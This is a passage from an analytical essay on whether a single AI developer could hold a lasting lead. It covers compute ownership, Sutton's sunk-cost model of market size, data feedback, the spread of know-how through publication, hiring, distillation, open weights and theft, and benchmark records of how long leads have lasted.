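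AI chips also need very fast memory next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. They can raise prices when supplies are short, and a large customer can reserve part of their output. But anyone who wanted to cut off rivals would probably need deals with at least two of the three.

No one company could buy up the American electricity supply. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, if used at full power all year, would amount to about 0.4 percent of the country's consumption. The scarcer resource is large sites with a grid connection or their own power plant, which can take years to build. A company that already has such sites can expand sooner than its rivals, but new sites keep opening in many places.

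Governments have more power than companies to exclude a rival. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though it has changed the rules several times. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and their share had been falling. The controls are probably not the only reason, since American companies have also spent far more. The controls could help the United States get ahead of China, but they don't help one American developer get ahead of another.

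Among American companies, ownership is concentrated but not in one pair of hands. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, and Google rents out much of what it owns. Epoch AI measures use in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power:

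| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These figures are rough because developers rarely reveal which chips they use. Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. On the central estimates, the largest developer had less than twice as much compute as the third-largest. It is not certain that OpenAI was ahead of Google DeepMind.

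Rivals also rent compute to each other. SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI and which now belongs to SpaceX, built two enormous data centres in Memphis to catch up with the leaders. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of one and part of the other to Anthropic, which will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered the full capacity. The deal makes sense for SpaceXAI only if the rent is worth more than the head start it could get from using the chips itself. An owner who believed AGI was a few months away might keep the chips, and from early 2027 either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

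Buying enough compute to leave too little for everyone else would be extremely expensive. Half of the world's AI capital spending is about $500 billion a year. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, and its listing and private share sale brought in another $107 billion. All of this money could pay for about a quarter of one year of the world's AI capital spending, and Anthropic would have nothing left for its existing bills.

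Epoch AI nevertheless expects compute to become more concentrated. It supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's AI compute and that their share grows by a third each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. At that point their compute could not keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute every year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Even in this scenario, two companies would share the compute unless they merged or a government pooled it.

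### How many firms fit in one market

Even if nobody can corner the inputs, rivals might drop out because they cannot earn enough to pay for them. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained how fixed costs limit the number of firms in a market. A sunk cost is money a firm has to spend before it can compete and cannot recover if it leaves. For an AI developer, research and training are the clearest examples.

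In the simplest case, all firms sell the same product, and customers spend a fixed total, S, whatever the price. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given. With N firms, the price settles at N/(N − 1) times the cost of producing one more unit. Each firm has revenue of S/N and keeps 1/N of it as a margin, so it earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost, F. New firms enter as long as S/N² is more than F, so the market can support about √(S/F) firms.

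Suppose AI customers spend $500 billion a year (S) and each developer has fixed costs of $20 billion (F). The number of firms the market can support is the square root of S/F, which is five. Each sells $100 billion of AI and keeps a margin of $20 billion, just enough to cover its fixed costs. A sixth firm would push them all into losses. Two firms would each earn a quarter of S before fixed costs, so only one can survive if F is more than a quarter of S.

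| Market sales (S) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | Firms the market can carry |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $20 billion | 5 |
| $500 billion | $55 billion | 3 |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | 1 |
| $2,000 billion | $20 billion | 10 |
| $2,000 billion | $80 billion | 5 |

The market has to become four times as large to support twice as many firms, because each new firm also drives down prices. This assumes that F stays the same, but Sutton's main insight was that in some industries F grows with the market.

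This happens when firms can attract customers by spending more on quality, for example through research or advertising. In a larger market, a better product brings in more revenue, so each firm has a reason to spend more on improving it. Its rivals have to match the spending or lose customers. In the last row of the table, sales have quadrupled, but so has the cost of keeping up, so there is still room for only five firms.

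In Sutton's worked example, customers choose whichever product offers the most quality for the price, and a firm must increase its spending by b percent to make its product 1 percent better. As the market becomes very large, the number of firms approaches a fixed limit N, given by N + 1/N − 2 = b/2. If b is 2, N is about 2.6, so there is room for two firms. If b is 6.4, there is room for five. The more expensive it is to improve quality, the sooner firms stop trying to outspend each other, and the more of them survive.

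Nobody knows what b is for AI. Developers need several times as much compute for each big improvement, which suggests that b is high. But customers may pay far more for a slightly better model if it can finish jobs that others can't, which would make b low.

The simple formula can still give a rough idea of where the industry is now. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Suppose all other developers combined have the same revenue, so that S is about $160 billion. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and the same split this year would put its spending on research compute at $25 billion. On these numbers, the market can support two firms, but at least five American developers are spending on this scale or trying to.

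One explanation is that competition is weaker than the formula assumes. Under the formula, each of five identical firms would keep 20 cents of every dollar of sales. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also paying partner fees and marketing. If every developer could keep 66 cents, a $160 billion market would cover the fixed costs of four developers. But Anthropic says that customers want more than it has the compute to supply, so these margins may partly reflect a shortage and could shrink once the chips on order arrive.

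Another explanation is that investors are paying for a future market, or for something larger than a market. In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (Smith, 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith recalls asking current and former OpenAI employees about the company's high costs and many competitors. They replied that neither mattered because OpenAI would reach AGI first. Smith compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. If enough investors think this way, the industry can support more developers than its customers can pay for, at least until investors change their minds.

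Sutton's model also leaves out some things that matter for AI. Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their advertising profits, and a government may keep a loss-making developer alive for national security. Followers may have much lower fixed costs than leaders, because they can skip experiments that have already failed elsewhere. Fixed costs are also hard to identify. Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will average an estimated $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity, but much of that capacity will serve paying customers, and Anthropic might be able to sublet some of it. If the full $103 billion counted as a fixed cost, even a $500 billion market would have room for only two such firms.

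Finally, Sutton's theory sets only an upper limit on how many firms can survive, so a market with room for five can still end up with one if something else favours the leader.

### Does success feed on itself?

User data might favour the leader. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a model in which a better AI attracts more users, whose feedback helps improve it further. In the model, compute and data are complements, so extra chips help less and less unless the developer also gets more data. Old data gradually loses its value. If developers learn from new data fast enough to outweigh this loss, a small advantage in users grows until one firm has almost the whole market, even if it never undercuts its rivals and nothing stops new firms from entering.

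Zhang and Zhang support this argument with equations and a calibrated simulation. These show that a natural monopoly is possible under their assumptions, but not that feedback is strong enough to produce one in practice. Their model also includes a force that works against monopoly, because customers care how good an AI model is compared with its rivals. A leader that stops investing therefore loses value quickly as the others improve.

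Since 2025, the market has not seemed to be tipping towards its early leader, OpenAI. OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and it has around a billion users, who should provide a huge amount of feedback. But Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. By June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described Anthropic as ahead of OpenAI because of its early focus on business customers, but said the lead could be brief.

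A defender of the feedback argument could reply that the quality of feedback matters more than the quantity. Programmers use Claude to write code, and a computer can check whether code works, so their feedback may improve a model more than ordinary conversation does. Anthropic could then be the firm that the market is tipping towards. By September 2026, the customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But business contracts often forbid AI developers to train on customers' data, which weakens the feedback loop in the business market, where most of the money is.

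Customers can also leave. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* points out that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing models, so a business that buys Claude there can try another model without opening a new account. Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third. That is still extremely fast, but one would not expect this slowdown if its advantage were reinforcing itself.

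Grogan takes the opposite position to Zhang and Zhang, arguing that large AI models have become commodities, products so alike that sellers can compete only on price. Most training data comes from the public internet, and the important techniques appear in published reports. His main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model matched one of OpenAI's best reasoning models in January 2025, at a reported training cost of less than $6 million. Grogan contrasts this with Amodei's earlier forecast that a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

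The comparison exaggerates the gap. DeepSeek's figure covered the final training run of the model behind R1, but not the earlier research or the cost of buying chips. OpenAI's final runs made up only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. Still, DeepSeek showed that a company outside the richest group could get close to the frontier. Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, also sells its own models, on a much smaller budget than the American leaders. Both companies give customers an alternative to those leaders.

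Events since Grogan finished his paper in March 2026 have gone against its strongest claims. He expected companies that build applications to displace the developers of the underlying models, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. Companies that sell commodities do not usually keep 85 cents of every dollar after production costs, even during a shortage.

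He has a better case about older models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* argues that frontier models have such a small lead that it is hard to keep a market advantage without improving them. A developer can charge high prices for abilities that nobody else offers, but those abilities become cheap once others catch up. This fits Sutton's theory better than it fits a natural monopoly or a commodity market. Developers have to keep spending to stay ahead, which limits their number but doesn't guarantee that the same one will always lead.

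If funding ran short, the developers with the best models would not necessarily survive. Google and Meta have other businesses to support them, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on continued growth and investors' patience. Failures could leave two or three sellers, or conceivably one. Even a sole remaining seller might not keep a monopoly on capability, because the failed developers' chips would return to the rental market and their researchers would look for other jobs.

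## How know-how reaches rivals

A developer that can pay for chips still has to know how to train a good model on them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), examines how developers could protect this kind of knowledge. It ranges from tricks for adjusting a model that can be described in a sentence to training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code.

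By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer that learned nothing new for a year would need nearly three times as much compute as its up-to-date rivals to match their models.

Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to copy. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, whose central idea is simple enough to explain to a rival in a phone call.

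### Publication

Google researchers invented the transformer and published it in 2017. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. At that time, leading labs usually explained how they made their models, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights and the mix of training text. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety.

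Google DeepMind has also become more secretive. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Frontier developers still release test scores, safety evaluations and a good deal of research, but much less about how they train their best models.

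DeepSeek, by contrast, has published details of its methods. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights, of which only 37 billion are active at any one time. The report explains how DeepSeek divided the model into specialised parts and trained it with less precise numbers to save computing time, and it gives the number of chip-hours used.

A month later, DeepSeek published its method for training R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. The company trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, on problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made many attempts at each problem, and training reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, which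 could save other developers months of work.

DeepSeek didn't publish its training data or its full training code. Eight days after it released R1, engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced a project to reconstruct the missing parts. Anyone following the published method also needed their own chips and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

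A leader can close this channel by not publishing, but hiring may then become harder. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where AI researchers work, told Nolan that DeepMind's restrictions may have made it less attractive to people who want to do open-ended science.

### People

Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, three in five joined one of three direct competitors, with 25 percent going to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

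The venture capital firm SignalFire has measured retention. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports its figures, which cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023. The table combines them with Zeki's:

| Developer | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 67% |
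| Meta | 3 in 2025 | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 78% |

The first column partly measures growth, because a fast-growing company has many hires per departure even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate. The second column is a better indicator of how much knowledge escapes. Even Anthropic lost a fifth of these recruits within two years, and OpenAI lost a third.

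Staff moves don't always narrow a lead. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic, than to move the other way. If this continued, Anthropic would learn far more from its rivals than they learned from it. But the favourite employer can change quickly. DeepMind made 49 percent of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and 18.6 percent in 2025–26.

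Some people who leave start new companies. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three other senior researchers to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. A group of people who had left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it had more revenue than OpenAI.

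Researchers who move to a rival can't lawfully take code or confidential documents, but they remember which experiments worked and which didn't. They also bring tacit knowledge, such as a feel for why a training run is going wrong. Nobody has measured how much of the knowledge needed to train a large model is tacit, but companies behave as if experience matters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

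DeepSeek is evidence that a developer can acquire this experience without hiring people from the leaders. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Like the bomb builders MacKenzie and Spinardi studied, they could learn by doing the work themselves. DeepSeek had been training models for only about a year before it released V3.

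Leading AI companies have few legal means of stopping employees from moving to rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using very high pay and strict non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for a certain period, to keep staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California law makes nearly all such agreements void. English courts may enforce reasonable ones, so DeepMind has more room to use them in London.

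It is unclear how well higher pay keeps staff from leaving. Meta had the lowest retention in SignalFire's figures, but the employees it measured had reached their two-year mark before Meta made its largest offers in the summer of 2025. Amodei was unwilling to match those offers at Anthropic.

### Model outputs

Distillation lets a developer learn from a rival's model without any contact with the people who built it. The developer collects questions, such as programming tasks, and sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher. It saves the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it, and often runs the code or checks the final result to find and remove bad answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers. Alternatively, the teacher can grade the student's attempts, and training reinforces the ones that get high grades.

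A student model learns from a teacher model's answers, but it doesn't receive the teacher's weights, its training data or the methods used to build it. Early experiments suggested that this was a serious limitation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the students' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the students had mostly copied its style and had improved little on tasks the examples didn't cover.

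Distillation works better when the student is already strong and the teacher shows its reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The student's score on AIME math problems rose from 27 to 57 percent, but its score on graduate-level science questions rose only from 49 to 60 percent. Distillation may therefore pass on problem-solving methods more easily than knowledge.

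DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind R1-Zero. It trained one copy of a medium-sized Alibaba model on answers from R1 and another through reinforcement learning. The distilled copy scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, fairly close to R1's 79.8 percent, while the other copy scored 47 percent.

Chinese developers have openly trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen model. They warned that relying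 too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Alibaba's researchers also described using OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this covertly and on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three of them used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic says it identified the developers from technical records and account details, and that other companies confirmed some of the findings.

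In April the White House accused mostly China-based actors of similar campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. In September, according to CyberScoop, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies and claimed that distillation was "the core" of their strategy. Later that month OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

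China's foreign ministry called the White House's claims "entirely baseless". In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the commerce ministry argued that the Americans had no evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also cited the short gap between American and Chinese releases as evidence against distillation. That evidence is weak if Anthropic is right that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

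The accusers haven't published the account records that would let outsiders check these claims. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. Still, the published Chinese papers strongly suggest that someone in China was using the outputs of American models.

It is much less clear how far distillation explains China's progress. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. A State Department message quoted in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* says distilled models may match the originals on selected tests but not in full performance. If so, distillation has closed the gap less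 than test scores suggest.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a rival could learn from them either. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, they would total 300 million tokens. That is 0.002 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3's basic training, and far too little to build a model like V3 from scratch. But Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved an existing model with 1,000 examples, so a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal after basic training.

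Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If the account is accurate, ByteDance's management thought distillation would save time but didn't consider it indispensable.

Leaders can hide their models' reasoning, ban suspicious accounts and look for the repetitive requests typical of distillation. Anthropic said early evidence showed its newer safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90 to 99 percent. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, unnamed sources claimed that the safeguards pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI's latest model, which they said was easier to distil. Nobody has independently confirmed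 these claims.

If the claim is true, one developer's defences achieve little while another developer offers an equally good teacher model. A leader well ahead of everyone else would have more control, because it could cut off the best teacher by keeping its model to itself, though it would then have no sales from that model.

### Open weights

An open-weight model saves a follower most of the cost of training. The download contains the finished weights, so anyone can run the model, examine its design or train it further. The developer can't see how people use it or recall copies they have downloaded. Users can distil it without fraudulent accounts and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word, which chat services normally hide.

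DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that explicitly allows distillation. It also trained smaller open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on R1's answers and published them. Know-how can therefore pass between several companies in two countries without anyone breaking a contract.

Most open-weight releases leave out the training data, the full training code and the record of failed experiments. Without these, a rival can improve the model it has downloaded but may struggle to build a better one from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is an exception and publishes all the data and code for its OLMo models.

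The rival also needs hardware. V3's weights take up about 700 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H100 chips. A small company can rent enough chips to hold them, but serving millions of users takes many more.

A leader can keep its weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models, but it can't stop a follower from releasing a model that is almost as good. This can make commercial sense for a follower with little to lose, because it attracts developers and reduces what the leader can charge. Open weights therefore limit how far behind a company with enough chips can fall, even if nobody releases the very best model.

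### Theft

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model gets much the same thing as someone who downloads an open one, except that the model may be the best in the world. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND define five levels of security according to the attackers that each should withstand:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
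| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminals and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. A few might have had some level 4 measures, while others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads a group that wants developers to be able to reach level 5. She stressed that her estimate was informal, and developers don't publish enough for outsiders to check it. Developers' security may also have improved since the talk.

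Google DeepMind recommends protection at about level 4 once AI does nearly all of its AI research without people. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' safety plans, objects that DeepMind gives no details and treats the levels only as recommendations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, is a first attempt to specify what level 5 would require. If Thiergart's estimate still roughly holds, a state that made one model its top target could therefore have a good chance of getting it.

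People with legitimate access can also leak weights. In 2023, Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and the weights appeared on a public forum about a week later. In 2024, Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think stolen know-how can be worth more than stolen weights. The weights are useful immediately but become outdated when the leader trains a better model. A training method can improve every model the thief builds, as long as the thief has enough chips and skilled engineers. Know-how is also harder to protect, because it exists in documents, conversations and people's memories as well as in files. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design.

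The main defence is to divide up the work so that few people know the whole method. The Manhattan Project did this on a huge scale, but spies still stole its bomb design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protection against the most capable states would require isolated buildings, intensive background checks and limits on travel and communication. Thiergart believes that the strict separation usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. A leader that adopted it might make fewer discoveries, even if it kept them secret for longer.

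### Independent rediscovery

Rivals may also find the same technique themselves. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. It explained that it had used reinforcement learning, and that the model did better with more training and more time to think. It hid the model's full reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. Several other developers released reasoning models within six months:

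| Developer | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | Grok 3 | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |

Moonshot and DeepSeek published their methods on the same day in January. Both had found that a fairly simple training method worked, which was to reward correct final answers. Neither relied on the more complicated systems many researchers had expected, which search through possible steps or score each step separately.

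These discoveries weren't completely independent. OpenAI had shown that the goal was achievable and named the general method, much as the Smyth Report did for the atomic bomb. Researchers at several laboratories had already published work on step-by-step reasoning. Some developers may also have learned from o1's outputs. DeepSeek told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that it had not copied reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in its training data probably included some AI-written text.

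OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Google announced its own, Imagen, the following month. Both built on published research into diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. Groups that start from the same research may think of the next step at about the same time.

However, cases like these give a one-sided picture of how fast ideas spread, because nobody can count the techniques that have stayed secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can easily notice a reasoning model but may be unable to see a subtle improvement in training. The British government kept its early work on public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades. A developer could likewise have a valuable technique that its rivals don't know about.

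### Do secrets need to last?

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that it is too late to contain knowledge about AI. They believe the global spread of transformer-based methods since 2017 is irreversible, and that trying to keep knowledge about AGI secret would probably fail and slow American progress. They would rather see the United States lead by inventing AI and spreading it through its own economy.

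Their argument is strong against permanent secrecy, but a leader may need secrecy for only a few months if AI progress becomes very fast. Thiergart says that once AI does much of the research, a developer that loses days, weeks or months to sabotage might never catch up. A rival that learned about a crucial technique a few months late could be in the same position.

How much a leader gains from secrecy depends on the speed of progress. At the eight-month halving time, rivals that find no improvements of their own need about 1.7 times as much compute to match a leader that has kept all its improvements secret for six months. A rich competitor might be able to buy that. If progress were ten times faster, those six months would bring five years of improvements at the old rate, and the rivals would need about 180 times as much compute. This is an extreme case, because rivals would also make discoveries,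 perhaps with the help of their own AI.

A leader could stop publishing for six months, keep its weights private and use its best model only inside the company, but it would have less control over its staff. If people left steadily at the rates implied by SignalFire's retention data, Anthropic would lose about 5 percent of its staff in six months and OpenAI about 10 percent. If 200 people knew a secret, 10 to 20 of them would leave in that time, and some would probably join a competitor. If only ten people knew it, there is a good chance none would leave, but ten people can't train and run a frontier model by themselves.

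The leader couldn't prevent independent discovery. The fastest followers released something similar to o1 about ten weeks after it came out, though OpenAI had told them roughly what to look for. The leader could more plausibly keep a technique secret for six months if it used the technique only internally and never mentioned it. A commercial developer that withheld its best model for this reason would still have to pay for its compute while selling only its older models.

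## How long leads in AI have lasted

Several organisations have measured how quickly rivals catch up. They give AI models standard tests, known as benchmarks, and compare when different developers' models reached the same level.

### Who has held the record

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, which allows comparison between models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year.

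GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

These figures make leads look shorter than they were, because OpenAI often replaced its own model. Counting by company, from Epoch AI's scores and release dates since June 2024, gives a different picture:

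| Company in the lead | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | still ahead in mid-June 2026 | 187 so far |

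OpenAI was ahead for 82 percent of those two years, and each time Google overtook it, OpenAI regained the lead about three weeks later. Its lead was more durable than a median of seven weeks suggests, but it was often tiny. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that beat the previous record, and OpenAI's scored 0.3 points higher, which is within the margin of error of several points on such scores.

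The ranking can also change when Epoch AI adds tests and recalculates the scores. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the index by 161 points to 160. In another version of Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still leads by 161.3 to 161.0.

The same scores give a rough idea of how far the other developers were behind in spring 2026:

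| Developer | Model (score) | Earlier leader with a similar score | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (161.0) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3) | 1.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark (154.6) | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7) | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max (153.2) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (152.7) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | 7 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3 Beta (148.9) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 8 |
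| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (149.7) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 8.5 |

The top two companies were only weeks apart, while the whole group spanned most of a year. Nationality doesn't fully explain the order, since SpaceXAI can buy American chips freely but was about as far behind as DeepSeek.

### How far behind open and Chinese models are

The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China, so measurements of the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag often concern the same models.

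Epoch AI measured how many months open-weight models trailed the world's best model on each day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in a similar study covering 2023 to October 2025. This estimate is generous to open-weight models, because they count as having caught up if they might plausibly be as good. When Epoch AI required them to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months.

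The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compares AI models using a method from school exams, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then looks for an older American model with a similar capability. It has applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro and to GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

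For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two Chinese models on hacking. It gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and longer attacks to carry out against simulated computer networks. Epoch AI has since published newer results, listed in its *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | Follower | Test | Lag in months |
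|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General (ECI) | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
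| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

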